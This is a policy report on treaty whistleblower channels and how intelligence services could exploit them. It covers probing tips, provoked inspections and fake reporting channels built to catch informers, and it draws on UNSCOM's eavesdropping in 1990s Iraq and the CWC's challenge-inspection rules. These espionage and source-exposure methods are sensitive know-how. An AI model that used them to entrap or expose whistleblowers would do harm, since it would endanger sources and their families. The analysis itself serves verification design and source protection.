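# Treaty whistleblower channels as routes for espionage and counterintelligence

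## What a treaty reporting channel is and how states can misuse it

A treaty reporting channel lets a person inside a country tell an international body, in confidence, that the country is breaking an arms control agreement. That body is the agreement's inspectorate, the organisation whose inspectors and analysts check whether states comply. The best-known inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. In this report, a tip is a report of a suspected violation, whether a person or a government sends it. The source is the person the tip comes from, and the accused state is the state it concerns, including the companies and laboratories on its territory.

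The idea is older than most arms control treaties. In the late 1950s, Seymour Melman and Lewis Bohn separately proposed that ordinary people report violations by their own governments to an international authority. In *Societal Verification*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993) called for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons that would make such reporting a right and a duty under national law. He cited a 1958 poll in six countries in which at least half of respondents said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. All six countries were democracies, and answering a poll is much safer than reporting to an inspectorate. Recent proposals for agreements on AI have revived the idea.

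Intelligence services can exploit treaty reporting channels by sending false tips through them, or by setting up channels of their own to catch informers.

### Declarations, inspections and insiders

Most of an inspectorate's work starts from declarations, which are a state's own account of what it holds and where. Under IAEA guidance, a state's list of its nuclear material is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. Under the Additional Protocol, an extension that widens inspectors' access, the state has 180 days to submit its first broader declarations. Inspectors then visit the sites and check this account by measuring material, taking samples and examining seals and cameras. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 such activities in the field, at over 1,300 locations, for 190 states.

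Inspectors have much more difficulty with sites that a state has not declared. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. To find undeclared sites, inspectors rely heavily on what national intelligence agencies choose to share. Nuclear weapons are a fairly easy case for inspectors, because uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, and some 300 sensor stations monitor for test explosions. Inspectors would have no such signals to help them find a design office or a workshop.

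Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, divided weapons development into research, testing, production and deployment, and argued that satellites and seismic sensors detect testing and deployment well but not research or production. No feasible number of inspections could cover every building able to house a laboratory or a production line. But research and production need many skilled staff, and some of them may talk. Portnoy acknowledged that workers may not know what their part is for, and that under a total ban on nuclear arms a small cabal could build three or four warheads that fit in suitcases.

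A government can also keep its people quiet through counterintelligence, the effort to find and stop those who pass its secrets to others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the main weakness of relying on insiders, because a violator can confine the work to a few people whom it has vetted and keeps under watch.

### One tip in six steps

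In an invented case, a machine-parts factory employs 400 people. Sixty know that one workshop makes rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Eleven know that the finished rotors go to a warehouse outside town that the state has never declared. Three know that the last lorry left on the night of 14 March. One of those three, an engineer, reports all of this to an inspectorate that works roughly like the IAEA.

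The accused state may learn of a tip before anyone has read it. States control the gateways to the internet and can log every visit to a website, according to WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media*. The log shows only that contact was made, but a record that someone at a plant opened the inspectorate's page on a particular evening may be all an investigator needs. Portnoy preferred that tips be sent by post. The inspectorate would mail test letters to itself from all over the country and treat missing or opened ones as evidence of a violation. This would expose a state that destroys mail, but would do little about one that only watches who posts letters.

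**First assessment.** Analysts judge whether the tip is credible, technically accurate and relevant to the agreement. Many tips will probably go no further. Portnoy's model for handling complaints from individuals was the European Commission of Human Rights, which had rejected about 95 per cent of some 4,600 applications since 1953 without asking the government concerned for comment. The accused state learns nothing more from a tip rejected at this stage unless someone inside the inspectorate talks. Analysts and inspectors are citizens of member states, and their home governments may press them for what they know.

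Both Portnoy and Rotblat warned that a government planning a violation might flood the channel with false reports to overwhelm or discredit it. Rotblat proposed disregarding anonymous reports and checking the sender's good faith before acting. This would reduce the number of false reports, but it would also turn away the sources with the most to fear and leave the inspectorate with a file of senders' names.

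The usual protection against insider leaks is compartmentalization, which means that each person who handles a tip sees only the part needed for their task. In the engineer's case, one officer would know how the message arrived and who sent it. A centrifuge specialist would see the description of the rotors without the sender's name. An imagery analyst would get the coordinates of the warehouse without an explanation. The IAEA (2014) told its member states that it grants access to safeguards information strictly on a "need to know" basis, keeps that information on a separate network and logs all activity there.

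Splitting up a tip makes it harder to judge. The IAEA also assigns a team to every state to weigh all the information about that state together, and its security goals include both restricting information and making it available for joint analysis, which are in tension. If the engineer writes twice by different routes, an analyst who may not know where the messages came from could easily mistake them for reports from two independent witnesses.

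Corroborating a tip means checking it against evidence that does not depend on the tip's source. The inspectorate can do some of this without leaving the office, using trade data, scientific papers, satellite images and other states' declarations. But a company that sells satellite images learns which area interests its customer. In 2014 the IAEA had contracts with about 20 such companies.

The inspectorate leaks more information when it asks another government for help. Portnoy proposed that it routinely forward each report to a rival of the accused state, which would use its own satellites and spies to decide whether the matter was worth pursuing. This might filter reports well, but it would also give the rival's intelligence service a steady supply of messages from disaffected insiders. The engineer would in effect be informing an enemy state, despite having meant to inform an international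 body.

Inspectorates can hardly do without intelligence from governments. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of hidden activity, while inspectorates have the legitimacy to investigate on site. But governments hesitate to share intelligence because doing so may reveal how they obtained it. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that governments are more willing to share if the inspectorate can keep secrets.

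At some point the inspectorate has to question the accused state. When the IAEA follows up on information from third parties, it always begins by contacting the state directly, often by letter. The state then knows for certain that the inspectorate is interested and in what, and it can estimate from the wording how much the inspectorate knows. Rotblat left the question of when and how to confront a government for further study, and this is still the most awkward step in the procedure.

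**Inspection.** If the answers do not satisfy the inspectors, they may ask to visit. The Additional Protocol gives them authority to do so at short notice, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the government to notify the site's owner or operator of the visit's purpose and the basis on which the inspectorate chose the site. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offers to send a team ahead to help the site prepare and to identify information that bears on national security. These steps have a legitimate purpose, since businesses have secrets to protect that have nothing to do with the treaty. But in the engineer's case, the notice would reach the warehouse manager, who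 could list eleven names from memory.

Information also flows the other way. Inspectors see buildings, machines and staff that may have no bearing on the agreement, and what they see may reach their home governments.

**Report to the member states.** The inspectorate reports its findings to the states that govern it, and the accused state may be one of them. That state's counterintelligence service then gets any detail in the report through official channels. Such reports also don't stay confidential for long. In 2014 the law blog Arms Control Law announced in *The 2013 IAEA Director General's Safeguards Implementation Report* (2014) that a diplomat had given it the IAEA's annual safeguards report, and promised readers the full text. The agency's board met to consider the report that same day. On 4 June 2026 Reuters quoted a confidential IAEA report on Iran, in a story that the Pakistani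 newspaper Dawn ran as *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026). The board released what appears to be the same report (IAEA, 2026) six days later.

### Why checking a tip exposes its source

The more specific the inspectorate's inquiries are, the easier the engineer is to identify. If the inspectorate writes a general letter about centrifuge manufacture, the accused state has at least sixty people to suspect. If inspectors visit the warehouse, it has eleven, and if they ask for the gate log of 14 March, it has three. But more specific inquiries also produce better evidence. The gate log might settle the matter, while the state can answer a general letter with a general denial.

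Corroborating a tip conflicts with protecting its source, and the conflict grows as the inspectorate gets closer to proof. Each question it asks and each site it visits gives the accused state a clue to what the tip contained, and therefore to who could have written it. Compartmentalization does not prevent this, because it limits what people inside the inspectorate know, not what the accused state can infer from the inspectorate's actions.

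An inspectorate can make it harder for the state to infer that an informer prompted a visit. It can wait before visiting, though the rotors may be gone by then. It can also look for other evidence of the same fact. If a satellite picture shows lorries at the warehouse, inspectors can cite the picture instead of the informer, though the state may still wonder why the satellite was pointed there. Or the inspectorate can schedule the visit among routine ones. The IAEA's 3,000 activities in 2024 average about sixteen per state, so one more trip to a declared factory need not stand out, although a first visit to an undeclared warehouse always will.

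### Probing tips, provoked inspections and fake channels

A *probing tip* is a tip sent to find out what the inspectorate already knows by watching how it reacts. Suppose the accused state wonders whether inspectors have heard of a warehouse. One of its officers poses as an unhappy employee and reports suspicious deliveries in the district, without naming a building. If the inspectorate's next letter asks about the warehouse by address, the state knows that the address came from another source and that it has an informer to find. The method works mainly when the inspectorate questions the accused state, and again during inspection and in the final report. During corroboration it works only for a sender who can observe the inspectorate's enquiries, such as a government that the inspectorate asks for help. Silence is harder to interpret, because the inspectorate may have known nothing, disbelieved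 the tip or chosen not to act. The sender also risks drawing attention to a place it wants to hide, so the method is probably limited to sites it is willing to lose, or to states probing what an inspectorate knows about somebody else.

A *provoked inspection* is one that a state brings about to collect intelligence unrelated to the agreement. The tip that triggers it need only be good enough to survive first assessment and corroboration, because the state collects its intelligence during the inspection. A state with a national on the team, or with equipment in the team's luggage, can see inside a building it could not otherwise enter. A state with neither can still listen from outside while staff telephone their superiors and move things out of sight. Even a true tip is a misuse of the channel if it is sent for this purpose, and an inspectorate has little means of judging purpose from the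 text of a message. Intelligence services have used inspections as cover, most famously in Iraq in the 1990s.

A *fake channel* is a reporting or recruitment channel run by the authority that would-be sources want to avoid. It captures the message before an inspectorate can receive it. The engineer finds a convincing website, describes the rotors and the warehouse, and unknowingly confesses to the state's counterintelligence service. No skill in the later steps of handling a report can undo that. Genuine channels depend on publicity, which makes them easier to imitate. The more widely an inspectorate advertises its address, the more natural another advertisement will look. Even a fake that fools nobody can do harm, because cautious people who have heard of it may stop trusting the genuine channel.

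### Where the evidence comes from

The public record holds few cases of anonymous insiders reporting to treaty inspectors. The IAEA's 2014 account lists individuals, along with governments and organisations, as sources of third-party information, which is information about a state from someone other than that state. It describes this information as a very small part of what the agency receives, and says that some proved accurate and some lacked credibility. Even a small share can matter a great deal. An article in the journal Russia in Global Affairs complains that such information lay behind almost all the IAEA board's findings that states had broken their obligations. The shortage of known cases is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that insiders rarely use the channel or that it protects those who do.

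Evidence on how states exploit reporting has to come from related cases: defectors, intelligence that governments give to inspectorates, doping in sport, and fake websites that security services set up to catch disloyal people. Each differs from the engineer's case in an important way. A defector has usually given up anonymity by the time inspectors hear the story. A government that passes on intelligence has its own interest in the outcome and a professional service to disguise the source. Anti-doping bodies deal with insiders much like the engineer, but the secrets at stake are rarely military. The fake websites show that security services will build such traps, but not how often a treaty's own channel would face one.

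## United Nations inspections in Iraq used for espionage, 1991–1998

In the 1990s American intelligence services used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. They were involved in two operations that overlapped in time. The heads of the inspectorate had approved one, but the organisers of the other deliberately hid it from them, according to the officials who later disclosed it.

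The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, with UNSCOM's help. Iraq accepted inspection as a condition of the ceasefire, and an embargo on its oil exports was to last until the weapons were gone. UNSCOM could go anywhere without notice, which few treaty inspectorates can do. A State Department spokesman later argued that the case was therefore unique and set no precedent. That is a fair description of UNSCOM's legal powers, but the spying depended on borrowed staff and equipment, which any inspectorate might have.

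### Borrowed staff, aircraft and intelligence

Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, had expected a quick technical job. In an oral history interview for Yale University, Ekeus (2000) recalled assuming that Iraq would declare its weapons to get its oil income back. Within weeks his first chemical weapons team found the ashes of documents outside a laboratory. In June 1991 Iraqi guards opened fire when inspectors chased a convoy of lorries leaving a suspected nuclear site by the back gate. UNSCOM would have to search for what Iraq was hiding, but the UN had no reconnaissance aircraft and nobody trained to read aerial photographs.

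Governments supplied both. Ritter (1998), a former US Marine intelligence officer who joined UNSCOM in September 1991, described the arrangements in another Yale interview. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane and its pilots and paid the whole cost. UNSCOM chose the targets, but the film went to Washington, and at first UNSCOM received only prints and written reports. In Bahrain, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia set up an office called Gateway, where inspectors received secret briefings before a mission and reported back afterwards. From 1995, the US Department of Defense paid Ritter's salary. The United States was the largest contributor, but Richard Butler, the Australian who succeeded Ekeus in 1997, told Time that 40 or more other nations had helped.

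Each inspector signed a contract to report only to the chairman. Ekeus believed that most inspectors kept to it. Ritter said that every inspector supplied by a government briefed that government afterwards, and that it was naive to expect anything else. Ritter is more convincing, because an expert on loan returns to an employer who decides their next job. According to Ritter, Ekeus partly accepted this and allowed inspectors to brief their governments as long as the government asked Ekeus first.

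### Shake the Tree

By the mid-1990s UNSCOM believed that Iraq was moving weapons parts and documents by lorry before inspectors could reach them. The units that hid the material also guarded President Saddam Hussein, and they coordinated by radio. Ritter proposed intercepting their communications. According to Lippman and Gellman's *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (1999), Ekeus approved the plan in 1996, and inspectors began carrying commercial radio scanners that Ritter had requested from Israeli intelligence. Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), an American television documentary, credits the CIA with the listening devices and reports that CIA officers helped plan the missions. The operation was called Shake the Tree.

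The inspectors provoked a reaction from the Iraqis and recorded it. A team drove to a sensitive site without telling the Iraqis where it was going. Guards blocked the road and called their superiors. The U-2 overhead photographed any vehicles that left. Inspectors posted around the area wrote down licence plates, times and who picked up a radio, while colleagues recorded the traffic on scanners hidden in their backpacks. Analysts then compared the records. If one officer lifted a handset just as another answered across town, the two were probably talking, and the analysts could ask why a missile specialist needed to speak to a palace guard. Ritter said he sometimes provoked a reaction at a site where UNSCOM knew there was nothing to find, as a baseline for the others.

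The inspectors could not decode the recordings, so couriers took them to Israel, Britain and later the United States, and the transcripts came back too late to help inspectors stop a lorry. The recordings did help UNSCOM understand how Iraq hid things, but most of the material was chatter. According to Time, the British analysts who worked through thousands of hours of it found 99 per cent useless. The rest was ambiguous. Because the same men protected the weapons programmes and the president, a burst of anxious radio calls could mean that inspectors were close to missile parts or only to a palace. Ritter was certain in 1998 that Iraq still had weapons, but American-led search teams found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

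Ekeus, the inspectorate's chairman, defended the listening as a countermeasure, since Iraq was already eavesdropping on the inspectors. He said he had made sure that several countries took part and that the United States did not lead. In early 1997 he also told members of the Security Council that tracking weapons might produce information useful for tracking Saddam Hussein. In this first phase, then, he had accepted and disclosed that governments could gain intelligence as a side effect of the inspections. David Kay, who had led early nuclear inspections, told Frontline that cooperation with intelligence agencies was always "a bargain with the devil", because the agencies would sooner or later use the access for their own missions.

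In March 1998, after UNSCOM decided that it was too dangerous for inspectors to carry scanners, the United States replaced them with automatic devices that sent intercepted signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. The United States allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the results. Lippman and Gellman report that Israel had provided complete transcripts, whereas the NSA returned partial ones. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work. UNSCOM could not check this, and its staff grew so suspicious that the Americans invited them to NSA headquarters to look at the raw material.

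Ritter later said that an Australian specialist whom UNSCOM sent to Baghdad in July 1998 to help with the collection had told him he was worried. The specialist was handling a very large volume of data, had no feedback on whether any of it was useful, and thought the operation went beyond UNSCOM's purpose. *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999) includes this account and notes that press reports of the 1998 phase differ widely. One newspaper reported that a single CIA officer set up a single device, while a magazine reported that several military intelligence officers planted bugs around the city. The chairman still knew that the operation existed but no longer knew what it collected.

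How much the United States gained is also in dispute. American officials said the intelligence they kept had little value. Ritter told Frontline that when American aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, they hit a barracks in Tikrit that only his inspection team could have identified. Butler doubted this, reasoning that the Pentagon had many other sources and was unlikely to rely on just one to choose targets.

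### The hidden antennas

The second operation used the video cameras that UNSCOM began installing at Iraqi factories and research sites in May 1993. The network eventually covered more than 300 sites. For three years the cameras recorded onto tape, which inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations that American technicians built and maintained.

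Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, published in The Washington Post, that those technicians were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the relays and placed some relays near important junctions of the Iraqi army's communications network. Iraqi commanders spoke to their units in the field over microwave links, whose narrow beams between hilltops are hard to intercept from an aircraft or satellite. The camera relays gave the Americans a reason to put equipment on the ground near those beams.

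The intercepted traffic was mostly ordinary military business. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. In *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, Springer singled out this difference from Shake the Tree and one other, that UNSCOM did not know about the interception. American officials explained that they had wanted their own source in case the multinational body stopped working as it had been. They had considered the risk that discovery would discredit arms control inspections in general, but thought discovery unlikely enough to go ahead.

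They did not tell Ekeus or Butler, but the CIA told Duelfer, the deputy to both, so that he could help keep UNSCOM's headquarters staff from interfering. Duelfer did not return the newspaper's calls.

Ekeus at first doubted that the antennas existed. He told Gellman that the relay stations stood in the open on Iraqi territory and that Iraqi counterintelligence agents, who were "dismantling these stations all the time", would have noticed any part that did not belong. The objection is serious, but it assumes that the Iraqis could tell an intercepting antenna from the rest of a radio relay built by a skilled engineer. In April 1999 Ekeus told Frontline that the operation had been wrong and showed a "fatal lack of judgment", so he seems to have come to believe that it took place. A year later, in the Yale interview, he would not say whether undercover work inside UNSCOM had happened, but he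 seems to have been thinking of his successor's period.

The operation probably took place, although the evidence consists of documents describing it and statements by unnamed American officials, and does not include a recovered antenna. Frontline's version adds little because it comes from Gellman himself. But after a senior American official flatly denied in January 1999 placing agents on UN teams, spokesmen for the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA all declined to repeat the denial when Gellman asked again in late February.

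### Iraqi spying and the secrecy it produced

Iraq worked hard to find out where inspectors would go next. Its agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms, offices and conference rooms, tapped their telephones and monitored their radios. They operated in Baghdad, in Bahrain and at UN headquarters in New York. *Disarming Iraq* (Phillips 2002) gives this account, much of it drawn from former inspectors. It was written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that was arguing for a harder line on Iraq. When Ekeus met the defector Hussein Kamel in 1995, Kamel recognised UNSCOM's own interpreter as an Iraqi agent he had planted there himself.

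Information about inspections also leaked through governments. According to Ritter, Russian embassy officials in Baghdad met the Russian inspectors and then briefed Iraq's deputy prime minister. The inspectors' equipment could also reveal their plans. UNSCOM had to train divers before searching the Tigris for missile parts, and Ekeus recalled that when the rubber suits arrived on the plane, the Iraqis could see that the inspectors planned something with water.

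A panel of former inspectors concluded that only half a dozen of UNSCOM's 260 inspections actually surprised the Iraqis. Ritter said he had run hundreds of inspections without notice. His number may not fit the total of 260, but the two accounts could both be broadly right, because the Iraqis could still detect an unannounced inspection before it reached the site. Iraqi escorts followed every convoy and reported each turn by radio, and Ritter said Iraq's standard time for clearing out a site was fifteen minutes.

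Potential sources faced far greater danger than the inspectors did. According to Kay, whom Phillips quotes, the first Iraqi to describe the country's uranium enrichment after the war had faked his own death on a road so that nobody would look for him. Less than two months after he got out, a journalist published his story, and the regime killed his relatives down to second cousins. An inspectorate may therefore have to protect a source's family for years from disclosures it does not control.

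UNSCOM responded by compartmentalizing information. Ekeus restricted plans for the next inspection to himself, the mission planner and the operations officer, and the team did not learn the target before reaching Iraq. Ritter went further by giving his drivers sealed envelopes to open once the convoy was moving, which told them the destination but not what they were to look for. He also refused to file some of his reports and offered to go through them with the chairman in person. UNSCOM kept details from the Security Council too, because it suspected that France and Russia were passing information to Iraq. Ritter admitted that this lost UNSCOM support, because when Iraq blocked access to a site, UNSCOM could not tell the Council exactly why it wanted to get in.

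The secrecy also made it easy to use UNSCOM's premises and equipment for spying. The chief designer of the camera relays visited Iraq repeatedly between September 1995 and June 1996 for what he called maintenance. He explained so little of his work that UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed with him several times. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. Gellman does not say outright that the quarrel was the reason, but the designer evidently kept his access despite his secrecy.

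Ritter described a similar experience to Frontline. He said he once came across activity that he suspected was on behalf of the United States, and took his concerns to Duelfer. He said Duelfer advised him to stop looking into it because he was getting into national security matters and might end up facing the FBI. Ritter did not say what the activity was, and his account is the only source for the conversation. If both he and Gellman are right, he had complained to the one person at the top of UNSCOM whom the CIA had already briefed.

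UNSCOM's technicians also picked up short bursts of radio transmission from the ground whenever a U-2 passed over, but never worked out who was sending them. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions too, and reported to Tehran that the Americans seemed to be running an eavesdropping operation from the UN building. Britain intercepted his message and asked the NSA for an explanation in May 1997, but did not get one. By his own account, the chairman of UNSCOM still had no grounds for suspicion at that time.

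Even experienced insiders overestimated how much they knew. In February 1999 Ritter insisted that no American spies could have worked under UNSCOM cover in Baghdad without his knowing. The intelligence veterans Vest and Madsen interviewed thought he probably would not have known. Gellman's report on the antennas, published days later, supports the veterans' view.

Where staff are used to being told that they do not need to know, that answer can hide both operations that serve the inspectorate and operations that exploit it. The chairman can demand access to any compartment, but only if he knows it exists. An office that handled tips in the same way would have the same weakness. If only one officer knew who had sent a message, that officer could pass the name to a government, and colleagues who asked questions would appear to be breaking the rules.

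### Disclosure and the end of UNSCOM

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before the American and British bombing began, and Iraq did not let them return. Three weeks later The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. Butler denied it that day, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?* (1999). American officials soon confirmed the eavesdropping but said it was meant to help UNSCOM and that anything else they had learned was a bonus. Gellman's report on the antennas, published on 2 March, contradicted that defence. Butler reportedly told associates that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

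The disclosures cannot have ended the inspections, which had already stopped when the first story appeared. Kay told Frontline that Iraqi obstruction had undermined UNSCOM, though he also thought Ritter had effectively ended it by talking about the intelligence work. Ekeus blamed the Security Council, which was no longer united in backing its inspectors. The disclosures did make it much harder to send UNSCOM back. Iraq had said for years that the inspectors were spies, and American officials had now backed up its accusation. Russia was calling for UNSCOM to be abolished. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Iraq did not agree to admit UN inspectors again until September 2002, and the sites went uninspected for almost four years in all.

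The espionage also hurt the United States. One retired CIA officer told Vest and Madsen he hoped the intelligence had been worth losing "the only access the outside world's disarmament experts had to Iraq".

### Whether UNMOVIC's rules would have stopped the spying

The new rules came from a panel chaired by Brazil's ambassador to the UN. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, recommended employing inspectors directly wherever possible, buying monitoring equipment independently, setting specifications for it and having qualified people maintain it. The panel also wanted the relationship with intelligence agencies to be "one-way only". Under the United Nations (2000) organisational plan for UNMOVIC, most staff would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Experts paid by a government could serve only in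 special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*, UNMOVIC would receive intelligence from member states but supply none in return, although it could talk to them to clarify what they had sent.

The employment rule alone would have done little against the hidden antennas. UNSCOM's inspectors had also signed a promise to report only to the chairman, but an intelligence officer who takes a UN job under false pretences would sign such a promise anyway. Having the UN pay salaries does remove one source of pressure on honest staff, since their next posting no longer depends on a ministry at home.

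The recommendations on equipment would have mattered more. The antennas got into Iraq because one government designed the relays, built them and sent its own people to maintain them. If UNSCOM had bought ordinary relays on the open market and used its own technicians to install them, the CIA would have had to tamper with the shipment or recruit a technician, both of which are harder and riskier. Written specifications would help only if somebody opened the equipment and checked it against them. Even that might fail, because Iraqi counterintelligence repeatedly took the relays apart and, if the antennas existed, missed them.

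The one-way rule would have prohibited the 1998 phase of Shake the Tree, in which the devices sent everything straight to the NSA. It would probably have prohibited the earlier phase too, because giving tapes to three governments for decoding goes well beyond clarifying information those governments had sent. A rule about where information may flow is also easier to enforce than one about purpose. The panel said that monitoring should serve only the aims set by the Security Council, but the Americans claimed all along that their eavesdropping did so, and nobody could have disproved this without seeing the transcripts.

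The drawback is that UNMOVIC would have needed its own codebreakers and Arabic linguists to listen to Iraqi radios. Phillips predicted for similar reasons that the commission would be weaker than UNSCOM. It would replace seasoned experts with a more geographically diverse staff of novices, who would face an Iraqi service with years of practice at deceiving inspectors. He overstated the case when he said UNMOVIC would have no direct access to governments' intelligence, since the plan allowed it to receive such intelligence. But he was right that the staff lent to UNSCOM had brought skills the UN could not easily hire.

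The reforms also did not end secrecy inside the organisation. UNMOVIC's plan still limited knowledge of inspection sites and timing to those who needed it, which was justified given Iraq's behaviour, but a well-placed deputy could still have used that secrecy to tell a colleague to stop asking questions.

### How a tip could do the same work

No planted tip is known to have triggered any of these inspections. UNSCOM chose its own targets using U-2 photographs, records of Iraqi imports, interviews, defectors and intelligence from governments. The antennas required only maintenance visits, not inspections. The Iraqi case therefore shows how a state can collect intelligence under cover of an inspection, but not how it could trigger one with a false report.

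Shake the Tree does suggest how easily a tip could fill that gap. Suppose an intelligence service wants to know how a presidential guard unit communicates in an emergency. Posing as a frightened officer, it writes to the inspectorate that the unit is storing banned components at its barracks. When inspectors arrive at the gate, the service records the guards' calls from a satellite, an aircraft or an embassy roof. UNMOVIC's one-way rule would not prevent this, because it allows tips to the inspectorate, and the inspectorate never handles the recordings.

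An inspection could provoke useful reactions even if the components did not exist. Ritter got such reactions at sites he knew were empty, because the visit itself alarmed the guards. Finding an empty barracks would not necessarily make the inspectorate suspicious either. Ekeus estimated that about 90 per cent of the places that had looked odd in U-2 photographs turned out to be innocent when UNSCOM's helicopters took a closer look, so a false lead would have been hard to tell from an honest mistake.

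The obvious defence against planted stories is corroboration. According to the US State Department's International Information Programs, Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's first chairman, said in March 2000 that an inspectorate should have intelligence from several sources because a lot of disinformation was also circulating. Corroboration would stop a crude invention, but it would work less well against a service that chooses its target carefully, since a guard barracks with high fences and lorries coming and going at night already looks suspicious from above. Two reports from different governments may also come from the same planted story.

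An intelligence service that used false tips to trigger inspections and eavesdrop on the response would learn less than UNSCOM did. Most treaties put more obstacles between a report and a visit, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention's legal limits on abusive inspection requests. UNSCOM's recordings began to make sense only after many visits over about two years, with observers on the ground to match each radio call to a person. One false tip would yield perhaps an hour of agitated talk, mostly in code. To learn much more, the service would have to get inspectors sent to one empty site after another, and each visit would give the inspectorate's analysts another reason to ask where the tips were coming from.

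## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has unusually detailed rules against provoked inspections. It came into force in 1997 and had 193 member states in December 2025, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections, which are mostly routine visits to sites that states have declared. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site, declared or not, where another member state suspects a violation. No state has ever requested one, so the evidence on how the rules would work comes from the treaty text, mock inspections and one well-documented exercise.

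### From the request to the site

The treaty's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* creates the right to demand a challenge inspection, and Part X of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the timetable (both are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Only a member state can demand an inspection, so an insider would first have to convince a government.

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop in Washington at which 28 experts from eight countries worked through an invented case. The case begins when a worker at a chemical complex tells an American paediatrician that a plant there makes "gas warfare agents". The paediatrician calls the State Department when she gets home. American intelligence already has an intercepted telephone call about missing chemicals and infrared images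 of unusual work at night, and the United States requests an inspection.

A request for a challenge inspection must identify the accused state, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the observer the requesting state wants to send. It must also say which rules the accused state may have broken and give "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The treaty sets no standard of proof, and the workshop's participants thought a government need not reveal its sources. The requesting state can withhold the exact location at first, but the OPCW must pass it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

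The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. This takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the requesting state nor the accused state may take part. A delegate who abstains, stays away or cannot get instructions in time in effect votes for the inspection. If both states sit on the Council, any nine of the other 39 members can let the inspection go ahead by not voting.

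The Council would therefore stop an absurd request but probably not a plausible one made in bad faith. After the inspection, it must consider whether the requesting state abused its right to request one and, if so, whether that state should pay some of the cost. According to Tucker, a finding of abuse requires a two-thirds majority. An intelligence service that badly wanted to see inside a weapons laboratory might be willing to pay.

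Once the inspectors are on their way, these are the latest times the rules allow at an undeclared site:

| Hours after the inspectors land | What must happen by then |
|---|---|
| 12 before | The accused state receives the request and the location |
| 12 | The accused state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The accused state accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
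| 36 | The inspectors reach the boundary |
| 108 | The inspectors get access inside it |
| 192 | The inspection ends, if access began at hour 108 and the accused state did not agree to extend the 84-hour limit |

The accused state can thus know the location for five days before anyone enters a building. In the exercise, the request arrived on a Monday morning and the inspectors got in before dawn on the following Sunday. Ritter estimated that a site in Iraq could be cleared out in fifteen minutes.

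During part of the wait, the inspectors may work in a strip 50 metres wide around the boundary, where they can photograph traffic, sample air and soil, and inspect departing lorries within limits. They may not search people or private cars, and Tucker points out that staff could therefore drive incriminating documents home.

The rules on staff and equipment would prevent much of what happened to UNSCOM. All inspectors come from the OPCW's own staff, and none may be a national of the requesting state or the accused state. The accused state may examine the team's equipment when it arrives, which the workshop thought could take four to six hours. However, if a third state plants a false story with the requesting state, which then requests an inspection in good faith, the third state's citizens may still serve on the team.

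The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* further restricts how inspectors use what they see. They may not record information that they come across by chance and that is unrelated to the Convention. They also sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If they commit a serious breach, the OPCW's head can waive their immunity from prosecution. These rules would help against carelessness, but an inspector working for an intelligence service could still remember what they saw and pass it on.

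### Managed access in an invented laboratory

Managed access rules let an inspected site shield secrets unrelated to the treaty. The site in the workshop's exercise was a complex of about 50 buildings with some 500 permanent workers. One building was a three-storey research laboratory that the hosts said did confidential work for the government.

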